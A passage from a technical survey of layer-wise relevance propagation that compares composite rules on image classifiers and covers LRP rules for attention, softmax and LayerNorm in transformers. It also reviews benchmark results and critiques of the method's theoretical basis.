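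Samek and colleagues recommend the standard composite for typical image classifiers and expect other networks to need different rules. For example, they consider LRP-α1β0 too unselective for typical image classifiers, but it worked well for deciding which parts of a network to remove and for explaining a network that answers questions about pictures.

For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying LRP-α1β0 in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameter to tune. Applied uniformly, this rule gave the cat and the spaniel nearly identical heatmaps, so anyone who uses it this way on a deep classifier should compute a heatmap for a second class before relying on the first.

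## How layer-dependent rules perform in tests

Researchers adopted composites mostly because the heatmaps looked better. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) measured the improvement. They compared composites with single rules on two image classifiers, testing how much of the relevance falls on the object that the network is supposed to recognise.

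### Relevance inside the bounding box

The researchers tested the classifier VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labelled with one class. They also tested CaffeNet, a shallower network trained on Pascal VOC, whose photographs often show objects of several classes. For VOC, they computed a separate heatmap for every class present in an image, which gave about 15,000 heatmaps per method from about 10,000 images. Both datasets include boxes drawn around the objects.

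The score is the share of positive relevance that lies inside the box, with or without a correction for the size of the box:

$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{tot}}$ are the positive relevance in the box and in the whole image, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image in pixels. If the box covers a fifth of the image and receives 60 percent of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\mu_w$ is 3. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly has a $\mu_w$ of 1. The correction gives more weight to small objects, which are harder to locate.

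All the composites used LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers. They used the z⁺-rule or LRP-α2β1 in the convolutional layers, with or without the flat rule at the input. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also included guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU.

| Method | VOC, $\mu_w$ | VOC, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
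| Composite with LRP-α2β1 and flat rule | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite with LRP-α2β1 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite with z⁺-rule | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite with z⁺-rule and flat rule | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| LRP-α2β1 throughout | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| z⁺-rule throughout | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
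| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

On VOC, every composite beat every uniform rule by a clear margin. The advantage on ImageNet was much smaller. There, the composite with the z⁺-rule scored about the same as uniform LRP-α2β1 on the weighted score and slightly worse than the uniform z⁺-rule on the unweighted score.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning a rule's parameters, which is true for VOC, but on ImageNet the two changes had about the same effect. Switching from the uniform z⁺-rule to the corresponding composite raised $\mu_w$ on ImageNet by 0.095, and replacing the z⁺-rule with LRP-α2β1 within the composite raised it by another 0.093.

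The number of objects per image probably explains much of the difference. A heatmap that does not depend on the class can still score well when the image contains a single object. If a photograph shows a dog and a sofa, the heatmap is the same for both classes and puts relevance outside the box for at least one of them. The VOC scores therefore test class-insensitivity indirectly. The only other evidence on this point is example heatmaps for pairs of classes, such as a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat in one picture. The uniform rules highlighted nearly the same areas for both animals, while the composites separated them.

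LRP-0 was the best uniform rule for CaffeNet on VOC but the worst method for VGG-16 on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to depth, since by their count VGG-16 has 21 layers and CaffeNet has 13. Their explanation fits the advice to use LRP-0 only in a few layers near the output, although the two experiments also used different images.

A test of localisation assumes that the network bases its decision on the object. To check this, the researchers replaced the pixels inside the box with the average colour of the training images, and compared the effect with replacing pixels outside it. The class score fell faster when they covered the object, especially for small objects. So the assumption holds on average, but it can fail for individual images. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, mention classifiers that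 detect sheep in empty green landscapes. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the grass would do badly on this test. They also note that pointing at the centre of the image works well on many datasets, because photographers tend to put the object there.

These results provide little evidence for or against deep Taylor decomposition. The composite with the best weighted scores uses LRP-α2β1 and the flat rule, and the theory supports neither. Using the z⁺-rule in every layer, which is close to what the theory originally prescribed, gave the worst results of all the methods on VOC. The experiment did not test LRP-γ or a composite in the reverse order, with a positive rule near the output and LRP-0 below. It shows that certain mixtures of rules locate objects better than single rules, but it can't show that the root points are the reason.

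### Whether the heatmap follows the class

In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) measured class-insensitivity with a random logit test, which compares the heatmap for one class with the heatmap for another class chosen at random. A score near 1 means the two heatmaps are almost the same. The researchers ran this test alongside other measures on images from 50 ImageNet classes.

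Two scores measured localisation. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance that falls inside the object's box. If the box contains K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that fall inside it. The tests also included region perturbation, which is similar to pixel-flipping. It blurs regions in order of relevance and averages the resulting drop in the class score. The table gives the results for VGG-16.

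| Rules | Drop in score | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy | Similarity to another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule throughout | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| LRP-ε, then LRP-α2β1 in the convolutions | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LRP-ε, then z⁺-rule in the convolutions | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The z⁺-rule has the best localisation scores in the table, so anyone who looked only at the two accuracy columns would choose it. However, its heatmaps are the same for every class.

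Region perturbation barely separates the methods either. Blurring a dog lowers the score for "dog" whether the heatmap highlighted the dog because of its class or because it was the most conspicuous thing in the picture. Detecting the difference would require perturbing images according to heatmaps for several classes. Arras and colleagues raise a more general problem with perturbation. Altered images can lie outside the data the network learned from, so a falling score may partly reflect how unfamiliar the images are to the network. One advantage of the test over localisation is that it requires no assumption about where the evidence should be.

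Composites also lowered the similarity on the other networks, from 0.97 to 0.65 or 0.70 on ResNet-18, from 0.99 to 0.57 or 0.61 on EfficientNet-B0, and from 0.75 to about 0.4 on DenseNet-121. The improvement was smallest on ResNet-18, which is consistent with the trouble Sixt and colleagues had with composites on ResNet-50. However, composites lowered the similarity from 0.96 to 0.60 on a ResNet-50 that Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned on Pascal VOC, so they can help considerably on residual networks as well. That network had learned to recognise several classes in one image, which may make its explanations easier to separate.

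A method that drew fresh random noise for each class would get an excellent score, so low similarity alone does not make a heatmap good. High similarity is not always a fault, because two classes can depend on the same pixels. Pahde and colleagues found that some changes that concentrated relevance on the object also made the heatmaps for different classes more alike. They advise caution with such tests and cite a 2022 critique by Binder, Weber and colleagues.

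A 2018 sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and looks for a change in the heatmap. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot depend on what those weights had learned, though a heatmap that changes might still be wrong. Arras and colleagues object that the check examines a modified network instead of the one in use, so it doesn't directly assess the explanation of any real prediction. But it can still rule methods out, and it counts against using the z⁺-rule in every layer of a deep classifier.

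### A heatmap that follows the question but not the answer

The z⁺-rule nevertheless performed best on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark that Arras and colleagues built. In it, a network answers questions about computer-generated images of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Because the background contains no useful information, the pixels that should receive relevance for these questions are known. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparing or relating several objects.

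The network was a relation network, an architecture designed for questions of this kind, and it answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues tried several assignments of LRP rules. The best assignment used the z⁺-rule in every hidden layer and the zB-rule at the input, as deep Taylor decomposition originally prescribed. On average, this assignment placed 85 percent of the relevance on the right object. Applying the z⁺-rule at the input as well gave 80 percent, and gradient×input gave 43 percent.

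Composites did not improve results on this benchmark. Using LRP-ε in the last three layers gave equal or slightly worse results, and using it in all the fully connected layers was consistently worse. Using LRP-ε in every layer gave very poor results. The researchers tuned every method on the benchmark itself, so all the scores are best-case.

This success seemed to conflict with the finding that the z⁺-rule loses class information. Arras and colleagues suggested that the loss might dominate only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf tested this by training their own relation network, which reached 93.47 percent accuracy, compared with 93.3 percent for the original. They then compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with heatmaps for a different question about the same image.

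Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but changing the answer did not visibly change the heatmap. The average difference per pixel was small in both comparisons, presumably because most of each image is background, but about ten times as many pixels changed almost completely when the question changed as when the answer did. The random logit test of Pahde and colleagues gave a similar result. On a relation network, with the rule assignment that had scored best in the benchmark, the similarity between heatmaps for different answers was between 0.98 and 1.00.

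Both results follow from how the network combines the image and the question. Its convolutional layers reduce the image to an 8 by 8 grid with 24 numbers at each location. The network then pairs every location with every location, including itself, which makes 4,096 pairs, and attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair. Four fully connected layers process each pair separately. The network adds up the results, and three more fully connected layers select one of 28 answers. Information from the question therefore passes through all seven fully connected layers before the network produces an answer.

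Suppose a simplified neuron computes $\max(0, a + q - 1)$, where $a$ is 1 at locations with a cyan object and $q$ is 1 if the question mentions cyan. When the question mentions cyan, the neuron outputs 1 at the cyan object and 0 everywhere else. Inactive neurons pass on no relevance, so only the cyan object receives relevance through this neuron. If the question is about a red object, the neuron outputs 0 everywhere, and a similar neuron for red passes relevance to the red object.

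If the question stays the same but the answer being explained is "rubber" instead of "metal", the same neurons are active, because an explanation does not alter the forward pass. The new answer changes only the starting vector, not the matrices that the z⁺-rule multiplies together, which depend on the question. Seven fully connected layers are evidently enough to erase most of what that vector contained.

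The dispute is partly about what a heatmap should explain. If the question is whether a sphere is metal or rubber, the evidence for both answers is on the sphere, so a heatmap that highlights the sphere is in the right place for either. But a shiny reflection should count for "metal" and against "rubber". The z⁺-rule cannot show this because it never assigns negative relevance, and CLEVR-XAI cannot detect the omission because it converts every heatmap to positive values and checks only whether they fall on the object. The benchmark therefore shows that the z⁺-rule can locate the evidence the network used, but doesn't test whether the heatmap explains why the network chose one answer over the other.

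Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained the last layers so that the network answered "cube" whenever it saw a sphere, the heatmaps would stay the same, so nobody could use them to discover the error.

Arras and colleagues are less worried about class-insensitivity in ordinary image classifiers. They argue that such a network detects all the important features of an image in much the same way whatever class it will predict, and combines them into class scores only at the end, so similar heatmaps for different classes would be accurate. They may well be right about the lower layers. But LRP-0 heatmaps, which divide up the same class scores, do differ between classes, so the scores cannot all depend on the features in the same way. The near-identical heatmaps of the z⁺-rule therefore come at least partly from the rule.

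### Searching for the best rule in each layer

These experiments compared a few assignments chosen in advance. Pahde and colleagues also ran a systematic search on VGG-13, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-16. They divided its layers into four groups (low, middle and high convolutions, and the fully connected layers) and gave each group a $\gamma$ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives LRP-0, and setting it to 10 comes close to the z⁺-rule. They tried all 1,296 combinations, including those that reverse the usual order across layers.

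The best value of $\gamma$ depended on the layer. In the lowest convolutions, large values gave cleaner heatmaps and worked better for faithfulness, localisation and conciseness, which agrees with the usual advice to favour positive contributions near the image. The value in the fully connected layers most affected how much the heatmap changed with the class, as one would expect if class information has to pass through these layers first. The stability of the heatmaps under small changes to the image depended almost entirely on the lowest layers.

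The results match the Taylor theory only partly, because a nearer reference point would favour a large $\gamma$ at every depth. The best combination was also different for each measure. The researchers averaged the effect of each group over all settings of the other groups, which could hide values that work well only with particular values in other groups.

The search also showed that the best rule can depend on how a programmer has written the network. VGG-13 in this version contains batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales the weighted sum of each neuron. After training, the shift and scale are fixed, so they can be absorbed into the layer before:

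$$w'_{jk} = \frac{g_k}{s_k}\, w_{jk}, \qquad b'_k = \frac{g_k}{s_k}\,(b_k - m_k) + h_k.$$

Here $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation that the layer stored during training, and $g_k$ and $h_k$ are its learned scale and shift. The merged network computes the same function as the original network. Pahde and colleagues call this merging step canonisation.

LRP can still give different heatmaps for the two versions. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −4 to a neuron, and the normalisation multiplies their sum, −1, by −1 to give an output of 1. In the merged network the contributions are −3 and 4, so the z⁺-rule gives all the relevance to the second input, which raised the output. If the backward pass instead sends the relevance through the normalisation unchanged and applies the z⁺-rule to the original weights, the first input gets all the relevance even though it lowered the output.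 The derivation from a root point covers only the merged version because it assumes a weighted sum followed directly by a ReLU.

In the experiments, merging usually helped. For the z⁺-rule on DenseNet-121, the average drop in score under region perturbation rose from 0.15 to 0.31, and rank accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.72. Exceptions included the composite with LRP-α2β1 on EfficientNet-B0, where the drop shrank from 0.29 to 0.20. Arras and colleagues saw no improvement on their relation network. In the search on VGG-13, merging also strongly affected which $\gamma$ was best for faithfulness in the lowest layers, so a value tuned on one version of a network may not suit an equivalent version.

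In a more recent search, *EVO-LRP*, Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) tuned LRP separately for each layer of VGG-16, using a batch of 64 ImageNet images. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly generates variants of the best settings found so far and keeps those that score well. In the main experiments, the whole network used one rule, either LRP-αβ or LRP-ε, and only the rule's parameter varied from layer to layer. When the algorithm could also choose a different type of rule for each layer, the results were not consistently better than those from a single rule with tuned parameters.

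This is only weak evidence against composites. Zhang and colleagues say that composites were hard to tune because there were so many combinations to search and each took a lot of computation to evaluate, so the algorithm may have missed the good ones. Their comparison with other methods includes LRP-0 but none of the standard composites, so it does not show whether the tuned single rule would beat, for example, LRP-ε followed by LRP-γ.

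The measurements also have problems. The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot be greater than 1, yet the tuned LRP-αβ scores 1.46 and a competing method 2.24. Its sparseness formula increases as relevance spreads over more pixels, although the paper treats higher values as a sign of more concentrated relevance. The reported numbers must therefore come from formulas other than the ones printed, and it is hard to say what the algorithm optimised.

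The search targeted faithfulness, sparseness and stability, none of which requires a heatmap to depend on the class. Zhang and colleagues show clearly different heatmaps for a French loaf and a wine bottle in the same image, but they obtained them by subtracting the average heatmap over all classes. As with contrastive LRP, this subtraction can produce clearly different heatmaps even when the originals are nearly identical.

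## Rules for attention, softmax and normalisation layers

The rules described so far assume that a neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and then applies a ReLU. Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, also contain operations of other kinds. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector. In an attention layer, a token collects information from other tokens. The layer compares the token's query vector $q$ with the key vector $k_j$ of every token $j$, which gives a score $s_j$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $p_j$ that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors $v_j$:

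$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{j'}}}, \qquad o = \sum_j p_j v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The queries, keys and values are all linear functions of the token vectors, so each product $p_j v_j$ multiplies two quantities that depend on the input. The derivation for ReLU neurons found root points on a plane defined by fixed weights, and attention has no such plane. The softmax has no root points at all, because its outputs are always positive.

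Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation,

$$y_j = \frac{a_j - \text{mean}(a)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(a) + \varepsilon}},$$

so every output depends on every input. Anyone applying LRP to a transformer therefore has to choose a rule for each type of operation as well as for each depth.

### Where gradient×input fails to conserve relevance

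If multiplying the input of a function by $t$ multiplies its output by $t^n$, the relevances from gradient×input add up to $n f(x)$. A ReLU network without biases has $n = 1$, so relevance is conserved. A product of two inputs has $n = 2$, so its total relevance is twice its output. When $\varepsilon$ is negligible, doubling all the activations doesn't change the output of normalisation, so $n = 0$ and the total relevance is zero.

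*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that gradient×input keeps only a fraction $\varepsilon / (\varepsilon + \text{Var}(a))$ of the relevance that reaches a LayerNorm, which is about one millionth when the variance is 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. In an attention layer, the total relevance changes by an amount proportional to the covariance between the scores and the values, so some attention layers count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

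In a small example, one query attends to two tokens, and each vector is a single number. The query is 1 and the keys are 1.10 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 2 and −2, so the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is the relevance to divide.

| Method | Values | Query | Keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82, 0 | 2.65 |
| Conservative propagation | 1.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
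| AttnLRP | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21, 0 | 0.91 |

Gradient×input distributes more than two and a half times the output. The other two rows show the main proposals for replacing it.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

Conservative propagation, the method of Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. An attention layer then becomes an ordinary linear layer with weights $p_j$, and LRP-0 applies:

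$$R_{v_j} = \frac{p_j v_j}{\sum_{j'} p_{j'} v_{j'}} R_o.$$

The method also treats the standard deviation in LayerNorm as a constant. Only the subtraction of the mean remains, which is linear, so the rule is again LRP-0:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (\delta_{jk} - 1/N)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (\delta_{j'k} - 1/N)} R_k.$$

Here $N$ is the number of activations in the mean, and $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Neither rule needs special code, because a programmer can mark the attention weights and standard deviations as constants and then compute gradient×input as usual.

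Both rules conserve relevance by construction, but they assign none to the queries and keys. The explanation therefore shows what the attention layer collected from each token, but not why it attended to that token.

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits. For text, they began with a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens in order of relevance, and tracked the probability of the correct class. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, the area under this curve was 0.847 for gradient×input. The attention rule alone raised it to 0.855, the LayerNorm rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908.

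Using both rules gave the best score on every dataset, and the LayerNorm rule alone always beat the attention rule alone. On IMDB, a second set of film reviews, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient×input. Most of the improvement therefore came from LayerNorm, where the conservation analysis had found the larger error.

### Expanding the product and the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys too. They derive their rules by a Taylor expansion of each operation around a reference point $\tilde{x}$, but they arrange the terms differently from the original theory:

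$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} x_i + \tilde{b}.$$

The constant $\tilde{b}$ contains everything else, including the approximation error. This rearrangement allows the actual input to be the reference point. In the original theory, each relevance contains the factor $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$, so expanding at the actual input would give every input a relevance of zero. With the rearrangement, the same expansion gives gradient×input for that single operation, plus a constant that still has to be attributed.

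For a product $p v$, both first-order terms equal $pv$ and the constant is $-pv$. Achtibat and colleagues either drop the constant and rescale the rest or divide it equally between the factors. Both options give each factor half of the relevance. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory for sharing a joint payoff, gives the same answer when zero stands for an absent factor. Applied to attention, the rule is

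$$R_{v_j} = R_{p_j} = \frac{1}{2}\, \frac{p_j v_j}{\sum_{j'} p_{j'} v_{j'}} R_o,$$

where the small stabiliser of LRP-ε is left out. Without the factor of one half, each side would receive the full relevance and the total would double. True root points would not lead to this equal split, as the earlier example $f(x, y) = xy$ showed.

For the softmax, the expansion at the actual input gives

$$R_{s_j} = s_j \Big(R_{p_j} - p_j \sum_{j'} R_{p_{j'}}\Big).$$

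This time the constant keeps its share of the relevance, so the rule does not conserve relevance among the scores. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax with $N$ inputs outputs $1/N$ even when all of them are zero, which resembles a bias. In the example, the attention weights receive 0.75 and −0.25, a total of 0.5. The first score gets 0.41, the second gets zero because that score is itself zero, and the constant gets 0.09. Applying the product rule again divides the 0.41 equally between the query and the first key.

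The constant can also create relevance. If the two values are 4 and −8, the output is still 1 and the attention weights still receive 0.5 in total, but the first score now gets 1.24. When almost all the attention goes to one token, the softmax hardly responds to small changes in the scores, so the constant absorbs everything that reaches the softmax and the layer passes on only the half that went to the values.

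Another weakness appears when the scores share an offset. Adding 10 to both scores in the original example leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances of the scores become 4.16 and −3.75, which still add up to 0.41. If the offset comes from a bias in the layer that computes the keys, that bias absorbs the difference, but if it comes from something all the token vectors share, the tokens themselves receive these large, opposing values.

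Earlier methods enforced conservation at the softmax, either by passing relevance straight through it or by spreading the constant equally over the scores. Both options conserve relevance exactly, but they proved useless when Achtibat and colleagues tried them on the language model Llama 2. Relevances grew to about $10^{15}$, while those of AttnLRP and conservative propagation stayed between −4 and 4. The growth occurs because a score of zero can receive relevance, and the next rule divides by that score.

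### Results on language and image models

Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by running pixel-flipping in both orders, least relevant first and most relevant first, and taking the area between the two curves. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD v2, they counted how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer. To find the source of any improvement, they started with conservative propagation and replaced its rules one layer type at a time.

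| Rules | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative propagation | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention layers | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP also in gated layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| AttnLRP also in routing layers | – | – | 0.96 |

Gated layers multiply two activations, and the routing layers of Mixtral use a softmax to weight the contributions of several subnetworks. Over half of the gain on Mixtral came from these two types of layer. Conservative propagation originally had no rules for them, so Achtibat and colleagues extended it by holding the gates constant. On Flan-T5, which has only standard attention, AttnLRP scored 0.94 and conservative propagation scored 0.91.

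Methods that handle attention well can still be noisy on images. On ViT-B-16, a transformer for image classification, conservative propagation with LRP-ε in the linear layers scored 2.53. Switching to LRP-γ in most of these layers raised the score to 6.06, and adding AttnLRP's rules for softmax and products raised it only to 6.19. The choice between LRP-ε and LRP-γ therefore mattered far more here than the new rules. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax in image transformers when computing time is limited.

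Achtibat and colleagues chose the composite for these models by searching with the same kind of perturbation test. It assigns $\gamma = 0.25$ to the convolution applied to the input image, $\gamma = 0.05$ to ordinary linear layers and LRP-ε to the linear layers inside attention, at every depth. Language models needed no LRP-γ because their explanations showed no visible noise. They suspect this is because text is discrete, but they did not test it.

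### Comparison with removing one token

A direct way to measure a token's importance is to remove it and see how much the output changes. This leave-one-out score needs a separate forward pass for each token, but it depends only on what the network computes, not on how the computation is implemented. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores from AttnLRP's product rule also depend on the implementation.

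Their example is the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and an output of 24. The inputs receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. Removing any input sets the output to zero, so all three leave-one-out scores are 24. Treating the product as a single operation would give each input a relevance of 8, making the inputs equally important, as they are under the leave-one-out scores. You et al. suggest merging larger parts of an attention layer in this way before applying a rule, much as canonisation merges batch normalisation into the layer before it.

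An experiment confirmed the effect on two small networks that classified handwritten digits with linear attention, a variant without softmax. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but they multiplied queries, keys and values in a different order. AttnLRP's explanations for the two networks correlated at only 0.79. Their correlation with the leave-one-out scores was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

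You et al. then compared the two methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model. The table shows each method's correlation with leave-one-out and the separation between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first. Higher values are better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, separation | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
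| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

The two measures rank the methods in opposite orders on SST, while the correlations on IMDB are almost the same. Leave-one-out has the lowest separation on both datasets, possibly because it misses redundancy. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", removing either word may change little. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a reasonable property of an explanation, but it cannot be the final standard.

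You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST to its softmax rule. Their comparison doesn't isolate that rule, because conservative propagation also sends all the relevance to the values instead of half. They suggest that the rule spreads relevance evenly when all the scores are near zero, but the formula multiplies by the score, so such scores receive almost no relevance. They argue more convincingly that when scores are large but similar, the slope of the softmax at the actual input poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

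They also switched individual layers of BERT from AttnLRP to conservative propagation. This improved the correlation most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be more useful in the earlier ones. AttnLRP applies the same attention rules at every depth, and this result suggests that a composite might do better.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models often use activation patching. They run a model on one prompt, replace the activation of one component with its activation from another prompt, and record how the output changes. Repeating this for every component takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, but this estimate can be poor in deep networks.

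Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with the factor $c_j$ from $R_j = a_j c_j$, the same product that carries deep Taylor decomposition from layer to layer:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \sum_j \big(a_j^{\text{patch}} - a_j\big)\, c_j.$$

They compute $c_j$ with the attention weights and normalisation statistics held constant, as in conservative propagation, and with AttnLRP's equal split for gated layers.

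Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the gradient and RelP estimates with real activation patching on eight language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used 100 pairs of prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". The second prompt in each pair swapped the roles of the two names. RelP agreed better with patching across these models, especially for the outputs of the feed-forward layers and the running sum of layer outputs. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for the gradient estimate and 0.956 for RelP.

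This is also indirect evidence about whether $c_j$ is nearly constant. The estimate is exact if relevance is conserved and the factors do not change between the two prompts. A high correlation suggests that, for this task, the factors describe a real change in activation much better than the gradient does. It does not show that they are constant, because a correlation ignores errors of scale. The comparison also does not test AttnLRP's softmax rule, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use.

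### Relevance assigned to positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that existing methods lose the relevance of this information. Some models add a position vector $P$ to the token's embedding $E$ before the first layer. If a component of the sum has relevance $R$, LRP-ε gives the position

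$$R_P = \frac{P}{P + E + \varepsilon} R$$

and the token the rest, apart from what the stabiliser absorbs. With $E = 3$, $P = 1$ and a relevance of 8, the position gets 2. An explanation that reports only the token's 6 does not add up to the output. Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the explanation treats as the input. Ali and colleagues used the sum of both vectors, which keeps the relevance of the position but does not show it separately.

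Many recent language models instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the position. The rotation multiplies the query or key, so Bakish and colleagues again split the relevance equally and assign half to the rotation. This requires a method such as AttnLRP that sends relevance to queries and keys. Conservative propagation would give these positions no relevance.

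Bakish and colleagues report better results than AttnLRP on language and image models, including Llama 3, and in some cases the relevance of positions alone beat established methods. But their final score for a token sums only the positive relevances from its embedding and from its positions in all the layers. This discards negative evidence and breaks conservation, which the new rules were introduced to restore.

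### Derivations that came after the rules

Ali and colleagues called their rules, including the one for LayerNorm, "ad-hoc" and justified them by conservation. Achtibat and colleagues later used a Taylor expansion to derive a rule for LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation. They first considered expanding at the actual input, as for the softmax and the product, but the constant term would then have absorbed nearly all the relevance. They instead expanded at zero, where the inputs no longer affect each other's outputs, and obtained a rule that passes relevance through unchanged.

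Zero is a root, but the expansion there is a very poor approximation. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is 1,000, so an activation of 1 in a set with mean 0 and variance 1 has a first-order term of 1,000, but the actual output is about 1. The constant of −999 that makes up the difference must be either assigned to the same input or dropped, and either choice gives the same rule whatever the slope is.

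| Operation | Expansion point | Treatment of the constant | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | actual input | absorbs relevance | fails |
| Product | actual input | dropped or shared equally | holds |
| Normalisation | zero | dropped or returned to the input | holds |

Achtibat and colleagues give a general criterion for the constant, which is to keep it only if the function is nonzero at zero. They give no comparable criterion for choosing the expansion point. Using the actual input everywhere would have broken the LayerNorm rule, and using zero everywhere would have given products no first-order relevance.

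The conservation analysis made better predictions. It identified LayerNorm as the most serious problem before the experiments, and correcting that problem brought the largest gains. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) used the same principle to adapt LRP to Mamba models, which process sequences without attention. But conservation does not determine which of the two main methods for transformers works better. Although only conservative propagation satisfies it at the softmax, AttnLRP did better on Llama 2 and Mixtral, and the results on BERT depended on the measure.

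## Does the theory determine the rules?

The freedom to choose expansion points is also a problem outside transformers. Sixt and Landgraf argue that deep Taylor decomposition allows too much of it even in ReLU networks, for which the method was first developed. They were responding to claims that LRP is reliable because it has a mathematical foundation. A 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues, for instance, listed LRP's "theoretical underpinning" among its main advantages and called the method trustworthy for that reason.

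Sixt and Landgraf take the theory literally. At any layer, the relevance of a neuron is a number, but it is also a function of the activations, and the expansion one layer further down needs the derivative of that function. The root point may change with the activations too, so the full formula is

$$R_j(a) = \sum_k \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{\tilde{a}^{(k)}(a)} \big(a_j - \tilde{a}^{(k)}_j(a)\big).$$

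LRP software uses rules based on the relevance model $a_k c_k$ instead of this exact recursion. The model treats $c_k$ as a constant and never differentiates a relevance from the layer above. Sixt and Landgraf prove four propositions about the exact recursion. How strongly these count against LRP depends on how much of them also holds for the relevance model.

### The region where a root point is valid

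A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same linear region. Working layer by layer does not relax this condition, even though each step deals with a simpler function. According to the first proposition, the region in which a layer's relevances are linear is never larger than the region in which the part of the network above them is linear.

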